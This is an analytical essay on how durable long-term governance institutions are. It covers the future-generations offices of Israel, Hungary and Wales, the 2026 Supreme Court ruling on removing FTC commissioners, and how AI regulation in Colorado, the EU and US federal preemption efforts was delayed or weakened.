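In *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, the philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy distinguishes rules that bind elected politicians, such as Germany's debt brake, from trustee bodies that take over some of the politicians' authority.

Israel, Hungary and Wales each created an office to represent future generations. Israel's office closed after one term, Hungary's lost its independence within four years, and the Welsh office is still operating. In the United States, regulators with much stronger powers lost their main protection on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will.

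### Israel's parliamentary commissioner

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commissioner for Future Generations in March 2001. The idea came from Tommy Lapid, leader of the liberal party Shinui, and no public campaign preceded it. The only person to hold the post was Shlomo Shoham, a judge and former legal adviser to a Knesset committee.

Shoham and Lamay, in the *Handbook of Intergenerational Justice*, explain that Lapid had wanted a separate public corporation that ministers would have to consult before issuing certain regulations. The governing coalition would accept only an advisory unit inside the Knesset. The Knesset funded the unit from its own budget, with enough money for at most four professional staff.

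Shoham could give an opinion on bills in twelve fields, including education and the environment but not defence or foreign affairs. Knesset members received a summary of his opinion with the bill. He could also demand documents from ministries and state companies. When many former workers at a closed state chemical plant turned out to be ill, he asked for their medical files and the plant's safety rules, and took the story to the press.

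Shoham's strongest power was the ability to delay a bill, because committees had to allow him reasonable time to prepare an opinion. The Knesset has to dissolve itself if it does not pass the budget by March, so any delay to a budget bill threatens every member's seat. Shortly before the vote on the 2003 budget, the government wanted to postpone a law that would bring children with special needs into ordinary schools. Postponing it would have saved less than 1% of the budget, and Shoham argued that excluding the children would cost far more later. He let officials know that he would ask for more time if he had to, and they gave way.

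He rarely used this power, and only behind the scenes, but opposition had begun before he used it. He took office during a row over the Knesset's spending, at a time of welfare cuts, and the press called his post a luxury. Knesset members soon introduced one bill to reduce his authority and another to abolish the post.

The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) cites a Knesset researcher who said the office ended because members disliked its cost and thought it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that it had gone beyond giving facts to "determining morally what is good and what is bad".

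Shoham kept his post until his five-year term ended in 2006, the year Shinui lost all its seats. The law, in a translation by the Knesset Commission for Future Generations, allowed his removal only for misconduct, incapacity or a serious conviction, and only after a hearing. But the Knesset never appointed a successor, and it formally abolished the post in 2010. A fixed term for a single official thus has the same weakness as a sunset clause, because opponents only have to prevent the next appointment.

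### Hungary's ombudsman

Hungary's office had more staff, about 35, and stronger legal powers. A campaign group had proposed the office, and in 2008 parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, to lead it for a six-year term. He could investigate complaints, demand documents, comment on bills and take part in court cases over environmental permits. He opposed a large straw-burning power plant planned for the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage Site, and the developers never built it. Winemakers and UNESCO had also objected, so it is uncertain how much his opposition contributed.

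In 2010 the right-wing party Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to replace the constitution without any other party's votes. The new constitution took effect in January 2012 and merged the country's specialised ombudsmen into a general human rights office. Fülöp became a deputy there, more than two years before his term was due to end, and resigned later in 2012. The post of deputy for future generations still exists, but its holder usually has to ask the general commissioner to open an investigation.

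Fidesz probably demoted the office as part of a wider weakening of independent checks, rather than out of hostility to its cause. The same constitution requires the state to preserve natural resources for future generations. The party also cut short the term of the data protection commissioner. In 2014 the European Union's highest court ruled that this broke EU law, which requires data protection authorities to be independent, but no similar law protected Fülöp.

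### The Welsh commissioner

The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a commissioner to monitor them. The commissioner's office has about 20 staff and a budget of roughly £1.5 million a year.

*Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found only one working office of this type with any hard powers, the Welsh one. Even these powers are modest. The commissioner can review a public body and make recommendations, and the body must publish a response and explain any refusal, a duty similar to the one UK ministers have when they depart from the Climate Change Committee's advice. The commissioner has no right to go to court or suspend a decision. Someone closely involved with the office told Averchenkova and colleagues that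 it "doesn't have the power to stop things from happening".

Yet it helped to stop a motorway. The Welsh government planned to spend £1.4 billion on a 22.5-kilometre road around Newport. The commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued that the plan was incompatible with the Act and that the money would do more good if spent on public transport, since a quarter of Welsh families had no car. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road and confirmed that the Act had been instrumental. He also thought the road cost too much, so he might have cancelled it anyway. The national transport plan has since stopped treating new roads as the default.

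The Welsh office has already survived a change of commissioner, which Israel's did not. Howe's term finished in 2023, and the government appointed Derek Walker to succeed her. In 2026 a committee of the Welsh Parliament published a review of the Act's first ten years, and in June Averchenkova and colleagues described the office as a widely cited model. But from the passage of the Act until the election of May 2026, the office answered only to governments led by Labour, the party that had created it.

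### Does power make enemies?

The three records suggest that an office that can delay decisions makes enemies, while politicians leave a weak one alone because it changes little.

Israel is the best example of this pattern, although members tried to abolish the office before Shoham had used his power to delay. Hungary is a weaker example, because Fidesz would probably have merged the ombudsmen whatever Fülöp had done. Wales is a counterexample to the idea that a weak office changes little. But the Welsh commissioner succeeded by persuading a first minister who was free to refuse, and a government hostile to the Act could reject the same advice and publish its reasons.

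Weak bodies are not guaranteed to survive either. The US Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress and could not delay anything, yet a new Republican majority cut off its funding in 1995. Australia's Climate Commission only informed the public, and a new government closed it in a day.

A change in political control seems to explain these closures better than the strength of each body's powers. Israel's office lost the party that founded it, Hungary's faced a new two-thirds majority, and both advisory bodies closed after the other side won an election. Lewis found the same pattern among American agencies. Stronger powers probably add to the risk, but three offices are too few to show by how much. Public approval seems to offer little protection. Averchenkova and colleagues cite a survey in six countries that found more than 75% support for such institutions, but few people are likely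 to change their vote over one.

### What protects a central bank or a commission

A body that sets interest rates or fines companies makes more powerful enemies than an adviser does, so legislators usually give it stronger protection. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve 14-year terms. One term ends every two years, so a president normally fills only two seats in four years. Israel's office, by contrast, had only one seat, so it was left vacant when one appointment was missed.

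The Federal Reserve also pays its own costs, mainly from interest on the bonds it holds, so Congress can't weaken it through the annual budget. The FTC, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, is less secure. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, but Congress sets its budget.

Long terms give commissioners little protection if the president can fire them at will, so the law let a president dismiss an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), and Congress later wrote similar limits for dozens of agencies.

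### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

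Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. In his view, an agency uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against private parties or sues on behalf of the United States, and the FTC does all three. He added that protecting an agency from the president does not protect it from politics, because Congress often gains influence over the agency instead.

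Roberts's argument about accountability applies to trustee bodies everywhere. If officials nobody can dismiss make a bad decision, voters have no one to punish. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution has no provision on removal, that the founders disagreed about it, and that the ruling upset a practice dating back to 1887.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve by five votes to four. Trump had tried to dismiss a governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before her appointment. The Court held that he first had to give her notice and a hearing, and she remains in office while the case continues. The Court has not decided whether he has sufficient cause to remove her.

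According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Federal Reserve is so far the only exception for senior officials. The Court based this exception on the history of the first national banks, which, starting in 1791, were also free of full presidential control. It did not consider whether a task needs protection from short-term politics. A regulator for a new kind of danger is unlikely to have a similar historical precedent.

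### What Congress can still give a new regulator

Congress can probably no longer stop the president from dismissing members of a new commission if the commission can write binding rules or bring cases against companies. This would include an authority that licensed advanced AI systems. The president could not close such a commission or repeal its statute, but could replace its members with people who would rewrite its rules. Whether those rules lasted would then depend largely on presidential elections, as it does for executive orders, although rewriting a regulation takes longer.

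The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists some options that remain. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. Congress can also set a quorum (the minimum number of members who must be present) or require a supermajority of the commission for any decision.

Suppose a commission has five members, at most three from one party, and needs four votes to act. The president's party cannot loosen a rule without at least one vote from outside the party. If the president dismisses the two opposition members, the remaining three cannot act. This deadlock protects the public if companies need the commission's permission before they sell a product, because nobody can grant it. If products are legal until the commission restricts them, the deadlock leaves the public exposed. The commission also cannot tighten rules that have become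 too weak.

The Court noted that Congress may still create independent bodies to help with its own work, such as investigating and reporting. A revived Office of Technology Assessment could therefore have leaders protected from removal, but it could not enforce anything. Except in the case of the Federal Reserve, Congress now seems unable to give a body both independence and executive power.

### Making politicians answer to people not yet born

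The philosophical case for such institutions starts from political short-termism, which González-Ricoy and his fellow philosopher Axel Gosseries describe as giving near-term benefits too much priority over later ones. In *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, the philosopher Tyler John points out that a group without political power can usually gain it by winning the vote. People not yet born can't do this, though they may greatly outnumber the living.

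In a talk, John traces short-termism to ignorance of the distant future, lack of concern for it, and political pressures such as the need for re-election. He recommends research institutes within government, and "posterity impact assessments" that would make legislators examine a bill's long-term effects. He also recommends futures assemblies, in which randomly chosen citizens hear from experts and advise on behalf of later generations. Members would not need to win elections or please campaign donors.

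Telling people to think of others does seem to change some people's choices. John cites a Japanese study in which parents cast votes on behalf of their children, and a sizeable minority chose a different party from their own. This shows that the parents tried to represent their children, but not that they guessed correctly.

John's most original proposal would pay assembly members according to results:

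1. An assembly makes its decisions, and its members retire.
2. Thirty years later, a new assembly judges how those decisions turned out and sets the old members' pension bonuses.
3. Another thirty years on, a third assembly judges the second, including how fairly it judged the first.

Members of the first assembly want to please the second, whose members want to please the third, so in theory each assembly has a reason to look much further ahead than thirty years. In an appendix, the economist Charlotte Siegmann proves that these incentives can last if each assembly thinks it likely enough that the scheme will continue. But John concedes that bad behaviour can be stable too. If every assembly expects its successors to pay full bonuses regardless of performance, each can safely do the same.

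The scheme also depends on the durability it is supposed to provide. At a repeal risk of 4% a year, roughly the closure rate of federal agencies, it would have a 29% chance of lasting thirty years. A member who cared only about money would therefore value a promised £1,000 bonus at about £290, before allowing for inflation or impatience.

### Can anyone know what future people want?

Critics object that nobody can check whether a representative of future people is right about what those people want. Future people cannot yet say what they want, and they will disagree among themselves, as people do now. Fodor (2013), in *Institutional representation of future generations; successes and barriers*, interviewed representatives of four offices representing future generations, including Israel's and Hungary's, and found that no office had a precise definition of the people it protected. The representatives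 judged their success mainly by political pressure and by the appreciation of people alive today.

In Israel, Lapid's original bill defined future generations as people not yet born, but the law that passed had no definition, which gave the office a great deal of freedom. Shoham took up children's rights, and his best-known victory helped children who were already alive. Helping them may well have been right, but the member's accusation that the office was making moral judgements had some merit. In Wales, the argument about families without cars also concerned living people.

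One reply is that some needs are predictable. Averchenkova and colleagues assume that future people will at least need food, water, clean air and a healthy environment. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. It makes no moral difference that the child did not exist when the glass was left, and nobody needs to know the child's opinions to see the harm. This reasoning works well for poisoned water or a catastrophe that kills millions. It gives much less guidance on whether to build a motorway or borrow for a railway, because later generations would both gain and lose.

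The political philosopher Dennis Thompson would give trustees a narrower task. According to Tsai (2023) in *Taking Responsibility for Tomorrow*, Thompson's "democratic trusteeship" would make governments publish a justification whenever their actions might damage the democratic capacities of future citizens. Trustees would then have to judge only whether those citizens will still be able to choose their policies, without guessing which ones they will prefer.

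That would also make the trustee easier to hold to account. Anyone can compare inflation with a central bank's target, which may be one reason governments trust central banks with so much power. No such figure exists for the welfare of people not yet born, but critics can at least use evidence to argue about whether a decision is reversible and what it would cost to undo.

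## AI laws cut back before they took effect, in Colorado and the European Union

Legislatures often give companies a year or more to prepare before a new law applies, and opponents can use that time to weaken it. In May 2024 Colorado adopted the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States. It postponed the law in 2025 and replaced it with a much narrower one in May 2026, before any company had to comply. The European Union (EU) kept more of its AI Act. The Act's bans and its rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months.

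### A law its own governor wanted changed

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance or health care. Such a system can discriminate without anyone intending it, for example if a company trains it on past hiring decisions that favoured men. The law required developers of these systems, and the businesses that use them (called deployers), to take reasonable care to prevent this.

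The bill passed the House by 41 votes to 22, with most Republicans and about six Democrats against it, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on 17 May 2024, but objected that laws against discrimination normally prohibit discriminatory conduct, whereas this one regulated results "regardless of intent" (DLA Piper, 2024). He urged industry leaders to "fine tune" the law before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

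The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had asked Governor Jared Polis to veto Colorado's AI law, partly because nobody had checked which harms existing laws already covered. A week after he signed it, trade groups told him in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that the law was not ready and that they agreed with him about how to use the next two years. In June, within a month of the signing, Polis promised companies in an open letter that the law would be revised, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce the law, and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, its main sponsor, also signed the letter.

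### The delay to June 2026

Legislators failed to agree on changes to the AI law in their regular 2025 session. Polis called them back in August, mainly to close a $750 million budget gap, and also put the law on the agenda. Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* (2025) reports four rival bills and more than 150 lobbyists.

On the Sunday night of that session, Rodriguez thought he had a deal. It would have simplified the required disclosures, let consumers correct information about themselves, and changed how developers and deployers shared liability. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the deal "fell short", according to Alamosa Citizen's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state’s AI law* (2025). By Monday morning the deal had collapsed, and the legislature instead delayed the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

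The law's defenders voted against the delay. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Democrats cast all the "no" votes in the Senate and 12 of the 14 in the House. Representative Brianna Titone took her name off the bill and accused big technology companies of refusing any liability. Business Law Today did not consider the outcome a victory for those companies, because the law was still in place. That was too hopeful, since the delay gave opponents another full session to change it.

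Elected officials pressed for changes alongside technology companies. Senator Michael Bennet and two members of the US House, all Democrats, had asked for amendments in 2025, and a group of mayors wrote a joint letter, according to Complete Colorado (2026). Cities use AI too, and would have had to comply with the law. One critic warned that compliance costs would "continue to grow" if the law stayed, but its requirements had not yet taken effect.

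### The lawsuit and the replacement

Polis set up a working group in autumn 2025, on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. It included business, labour and consumer representatives, held some meetings in private, and published a proposal on 17 March 2026.

Three weeks later Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) summarises its six constitutional claims, including that the law would force developers to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. On 24 April the US Justice Department joined the case. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, the department argued that the law compelled developers to discriminate by race and sex, and also allowed them to discriminate to promote diversity. The reasoning seems to be that a developer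 who must prevent unequal results between groups may have to treat the groups differently. A defender of the law could answer that a developer can also remove the cause of a bias, such as misleading data, without setting a quota.

Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to void a state AI law since President Trump's December 2025 executive order against such laws.

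Weiser, the defendant, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines. On 27 April a magistrate judge barred the state from penalising any violation until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law. xAI had not yet filed that request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The law was still due to take effect on 30 June, but nobody knew when the state could enforce it.

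Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May and passed it on 12 May, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Polis signed it two days later, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The lawsuit was still pending then, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that it could delay the new law too.

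### The old duties and the new ones

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies to both |
| Assessing risks | Deployers need a risk-management policy and yearly reviews | Not required |
| What developers disclose | How the system works and its discrimination risks, to the attorney general | Intended uses, types of training data and known limits, to deployers |
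| What consumers learn | How the deployer uses AI, and what personal data it processes | That AI is in use; after a bad outcome, what part it played |
| Appeal | Yes | Human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $20,000 per violation | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The new law also has more exceptions, including special provisions for health care, insurers, lenders, schools and medical devices (Holland & Knight, 2026). The law does add one protection by voiding contract clauses that make a supplier or customer pay for a company's own discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives the attorney general's department $46,190 to carry out the law in the first year, assuming the department needs less than half of one extra post.

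Industry got most of what it had asked for. *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024) lists five requests presented in December 2024 on behalf of the Colorado Technology Association and two other business groups. The 2026 law grants four of them: narrower definitions, a chance to fix violations, an end to mandatory self-reporting, and no disclosures to the attorney general unless he has reasonable cause to investigate. It does not grant the fifth, which was to replace the consumer's right of appeal with a right to report concerns to the attorney general.

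They also got the chance to fix violations only temporarily. The working group's draft allowed up to 90 days for fixes, but legislators cut this to 60 and made the provision expire at the start of 2030. This sunset clause works in the safeguard's favour, because if a later legislature is deadlocked, the provision still expires and the law becomes stricter.

Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, blamed the Trump administration's opposition to AI regulation and the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent on lobbying, according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). Both probably mattered, but Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez himself had asked for changes before Trump returned to office.

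### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and requires companies to disclose others. Its most demanding rules cover high-risk systems. Some are stand-alone systems, such as software that assesses loan applicants, and others are safety components of products such as lifts or medical devices. Makers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

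The Act's rules start in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of the dates:

| Rules | Original start | After the amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The European Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
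| Transparency duties | August 2026 | Unchanged, except that existing generators of synthetic content got until 2 December 2026 to mark it |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand information from their developers, evaluate the models, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

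The amendment also strengthened the Act in places. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with powers to inspect premises and impose fines.

### Late standards or outside pressure

The official reason for the delay is that the rules were not ready to apply. Companies can show that they comply by following technical standards, but European standards bodies were still writing them. Many governments had also been slow to set up the authorities that would check compliance. According to the regulation, keeping the original date would have raised costs too much to be justified.

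Critics, including digital rights groups, saw this as a concession to industry and to the United States. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The Trump administration had attacked European technology rules and threatened tariffs over them.

The standards were late, so the official reason is not just a pretext. But the Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself if standards are missing, so a delay was not the only option. Late standards also don't explain why the amendment softened the duty to train staff. Companies used to have to ensure that employees knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures that support such knowledge. However, the amendment also added two bans and left the rules for general-purpose models alone, even though American companies make most of the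 leading models, so the EU was probably not simply giving in to pressure. Most likely, the late standards gave the Commission a good reason to do what many companies already wanted.

In November 2025 the Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties some time after the standards were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. The European Parliament and the member governments chose fixed dates instead. The Commission's version could have brought the duties into force earlier, but it would have let anyone who could slow down the standards delay the duties too. The committees that write these standards include many experts from the companies concerned. Under the fixed dates, late standards don't automatically postpone the duties, though they would again be an argument for doing so.

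The negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed about AI in products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One result was a separate arrangement for machinery, under which the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July, only six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun, so companies that had spent money to be ready on time gained nothing over those that had waited.

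The delay will also permanently exempt some systems from the high-risk rules. These rules apply to a system already on the market only if its maker significantly changes the design after the start date. If a company sells one unit of a hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling identical units for years without meeting the requirements. Each month of delay therefore exempts more systems, though those for public authorities must comply by August 2030. How much this matters depends on what regulators count as a significant change, because developers update most AI software often.

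### Why a law is weak before it applies

No job applicant in Colorado ever received a notice or won an appeal under the 2024 law, so when legislators considered replacing it, nobody could point to a benefit they had received and would lose. The costs were forecasts too, but the companies and cities that expected to pay them could hire lobbyists. Policy feedback, by which a policy creates its own supporters, can hardly begin until someone has benefited. The law's defenders were therefore mostly legislators, unions and consumer groups acting for people who did not know they had anything at stake.

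Delay is also an easy form of reversal to vote for, because a legislator can say that the law needs more work without having to argue, as a supporter of repeal must, that it is wrong. But people in Colorado who should have had the law's protection starting in February 2026 will have waited eleven months for a weaker version.

A long wait between a law's signing and its start date gives opponents more chances to weaken it. Colorado's legislature took up the AI law in three sessions between the signing and the revised start date. If, for illustration, opponents had an independent one-in-three chance of weakening the law each time, it would have had about a 30% chance of reaching that date intact. The approaching start date also kept the issue on the agenda, an advantage that opponents of an established policy usually lack. In Freitas-Groff's data, policies lasted mainly because people stopped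 paying attention to them.

Long notice does not always weaken a rule. The Montreal Protocol set deadlines years ahead, and chemical companies used the time to develop substitutes because they expected the limits to hold. In Colorado, the governor had invited companies to use the time before the law took effect to change it. Companies that took the invitation seriously had little reason to prepare to comply, and those that were unprepared then had a reason to ask for more time.

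The EU's experience fits this explanation only roughly. The EU kept the original bans and the duties for general-purpose models, which were already in force, and postponed the high-risk duties, which were not. But it also weakened the duty to train staff, which had applied since February 2025, and left the transparency duties almost unchanged even though they had not started. The high-risk duties were also among the most expensive in the Act, so cost may explain their delay as well as timing does.

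### Whether the changes were corrections

Supporters of both changes would not call them reversals. In their view, the original rules were badly drafted, and enforcing them would have discredited AI regulation. In Colorado, even the official responsible for enforcing the 2024 law called it unworkable. In Europe, companies would have faced fines for failing to meet requirements that nobody had yet defined in technical terms.

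They can also argue that the new versions will last longer. Most House Republicans voted against Colorado's first law, while the second passed almost unanimously. Its supporters ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union's Colorado branch to the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, according to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. Titone, who had fought the delay in 2025, co-sponsored the replacement. This fits Maltzman and Shipan's argument that divisive laws are more likely to be changed later. The new law is also small enough to build on. From January 2027, people in Colorado who lose a job or a loan partly because of an AI system can find out and ask for a human to review the decision. Some of them may come to value that right, which nobody could do with the 2024 law because it never took effect.

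This argument is stronger for the EU, which kept almost all the high-risk duties and changed their dates. Colorado dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, which was the main purpose of its law. Legislators could have clarified that duty or limited it to large companies instead of removing it. The replacement has wide support partly because it requires so little of anyone, and some of its supporters felt they had no better option. Dennis Dougherty, who heads the state's largest union federation, told legislators that it "may be the best we can do right now" but should not be a model for other states.

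Colorado's legislators also rewrote the 2024 law based only on predictions of its effects, many of them from companies that wanted it changed. If the law had been in force for a year, they would have known what an assessment cost, how many systems were biased, and whether any companies had left the state. A law that applied first to a few large deployers would produce such evidence sooner and at less risk to small firms.

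Colorado's replacement law may soon change. Representative Javier Mabrey voted for it because he thought some regulation was better than none, but he has promised a stronger bill in 2027 and wants consumers to be able to sue. Several business groups plan to press their own concerns while the attorney general writes the detailed rules. In Europe, a second postponement in 2027 would be much harder to defend as a correction, because the regulation directs the Commission to have the standards and guidance ready in time.

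## US federal AI policy and the attempts to override state laws

President Joe Biden's main order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. Congress has not replaced it with a general law on AI safety, so most American rules for AI developers come from the states. Since 2025 the White House, Republicans in Congress and much of the technology industry have repeatedly tried to override those rules. When federal law overrides state law, it is called preemption. By early December 2026 no attempt had succeeded, although federal pressure had helped stop a bill in Utah and had probably helped weaken Colorado's law.

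### What outlived Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The revocation ended the order's strictest rule, which required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the model's safety test results. The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The department began demanding this information in early 2024. That September it proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, but did not finish it before Biden left office. A finished regulation would probably have outlasted the order for a while, because regulations take longer to repeal than executive orders.

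Agencies had already done much of what the order required. They had hired AI specialists, written guidance and published studies, and Trump could not undo that work by revoking the order.

The Commerce Department had also set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. No statute established the institute, so the new administration could have closed it. Instead, in June 2025, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on national security and American competitiveness. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still work with it voluntarily. In June, the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill that would create a similar centre by statute. If Lewis's findings on federal agencies apply here, a statute would roughly halve the centre's risk of closure.

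Federal agencies still publish lists of how they use AI. These lists began under an order Trump signed in 2020, and Congress made them a legal requirement in 2022. Biden's order only expanded them, so revoking it left their legal basis intact. But Congress's requirement lasts only five years, until around the start of 2028.

### The state laws at stake

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning the largest and most capable. The biggest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Illinois legislators then passed their own version almost unanimously, adding a requirement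 for a yearly independent audit.

These laws are modest. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock points out that a company can comply with California's law by publishing a document that meets every formal requirement and reveals very little. He gives the example of xAI, whose plan describes its precautions only in general terms. He also expects the auditors in Illinois to compete by being lenient, because the companies they audit will choose and pay them. A federal agency could write detailed rules to prevent this, but he doubts that Illinois has the staff or expertise to do so.

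The states have an advantage because they pass laws. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Six attempts at preemption

| Date | Attempt | Who stopped or weakened it | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | State officials of both parties, then 99 senators | Nothing in law |
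| December 2025 | Preemption in the annual defence bill | Members of both parties in Congress | Nothing in law |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | States that went on legislating | A legal task force and a threat to withhold money |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a federal law | Congress has not enacted it | A request to Congress |
| July 2026 | Proposed statement by the FTC | Not final; privacy advocates dispute the FTC's authority | A proposal |
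| June to November 2026 | House discussion draft, then the FRONTIER Act | State legislators, unions, safety groups and House Democrats | A bill that one sponsor is rewriting |

The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years, with almost no federal rules in their place. House Republicans attached it to a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Republican governors and attorneys general joined Democrats in objecting. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise, abandoned it, and then proposed removing the moratorium from the bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

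That margin overstates the opposition. Once the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium was certain to lose, and even Senator Ted Cruz, its main advocate, voted to remove it. Many of the 99 senators did not object to preemption itself, which helps explain why its supporters tried again within months.

In November Trump called for a single federal standard, and House leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Unlike the embryo riders, preemption had influential opponents in both parties, and the leaders dropped the idea in early December because too many members objected.

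### What an executive order could do

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. A president cannot void a state law by order, as privacy advocates quickly pointed out. Only Congress, or a court applying federal law, can.

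ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by mid-June 2026 the administration had given no sign of withholding money from states or suing on its own over their AI laws, though the Justice Department had joined xAI's case against Colorado. State legislators, including some Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year.

The threat still had some effect. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a law much like California's, and a House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and that the bill then died. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with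 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

The White House published its framework for a federal law on 20 March, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's reply that the FTC has no such authority. By then Colorado had replaced its law with a narrower one, before any court ruled on the original.

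These executive actions have little legal force, but they take the administration little effort and can influence a state that wants to avoid a fight. The next president could also easily withdraw them.

### A draft in which everything would expire

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft offered states and safety advocates federal duties in return for preemption, whereas the 2025 moratorium had offered them nothing.

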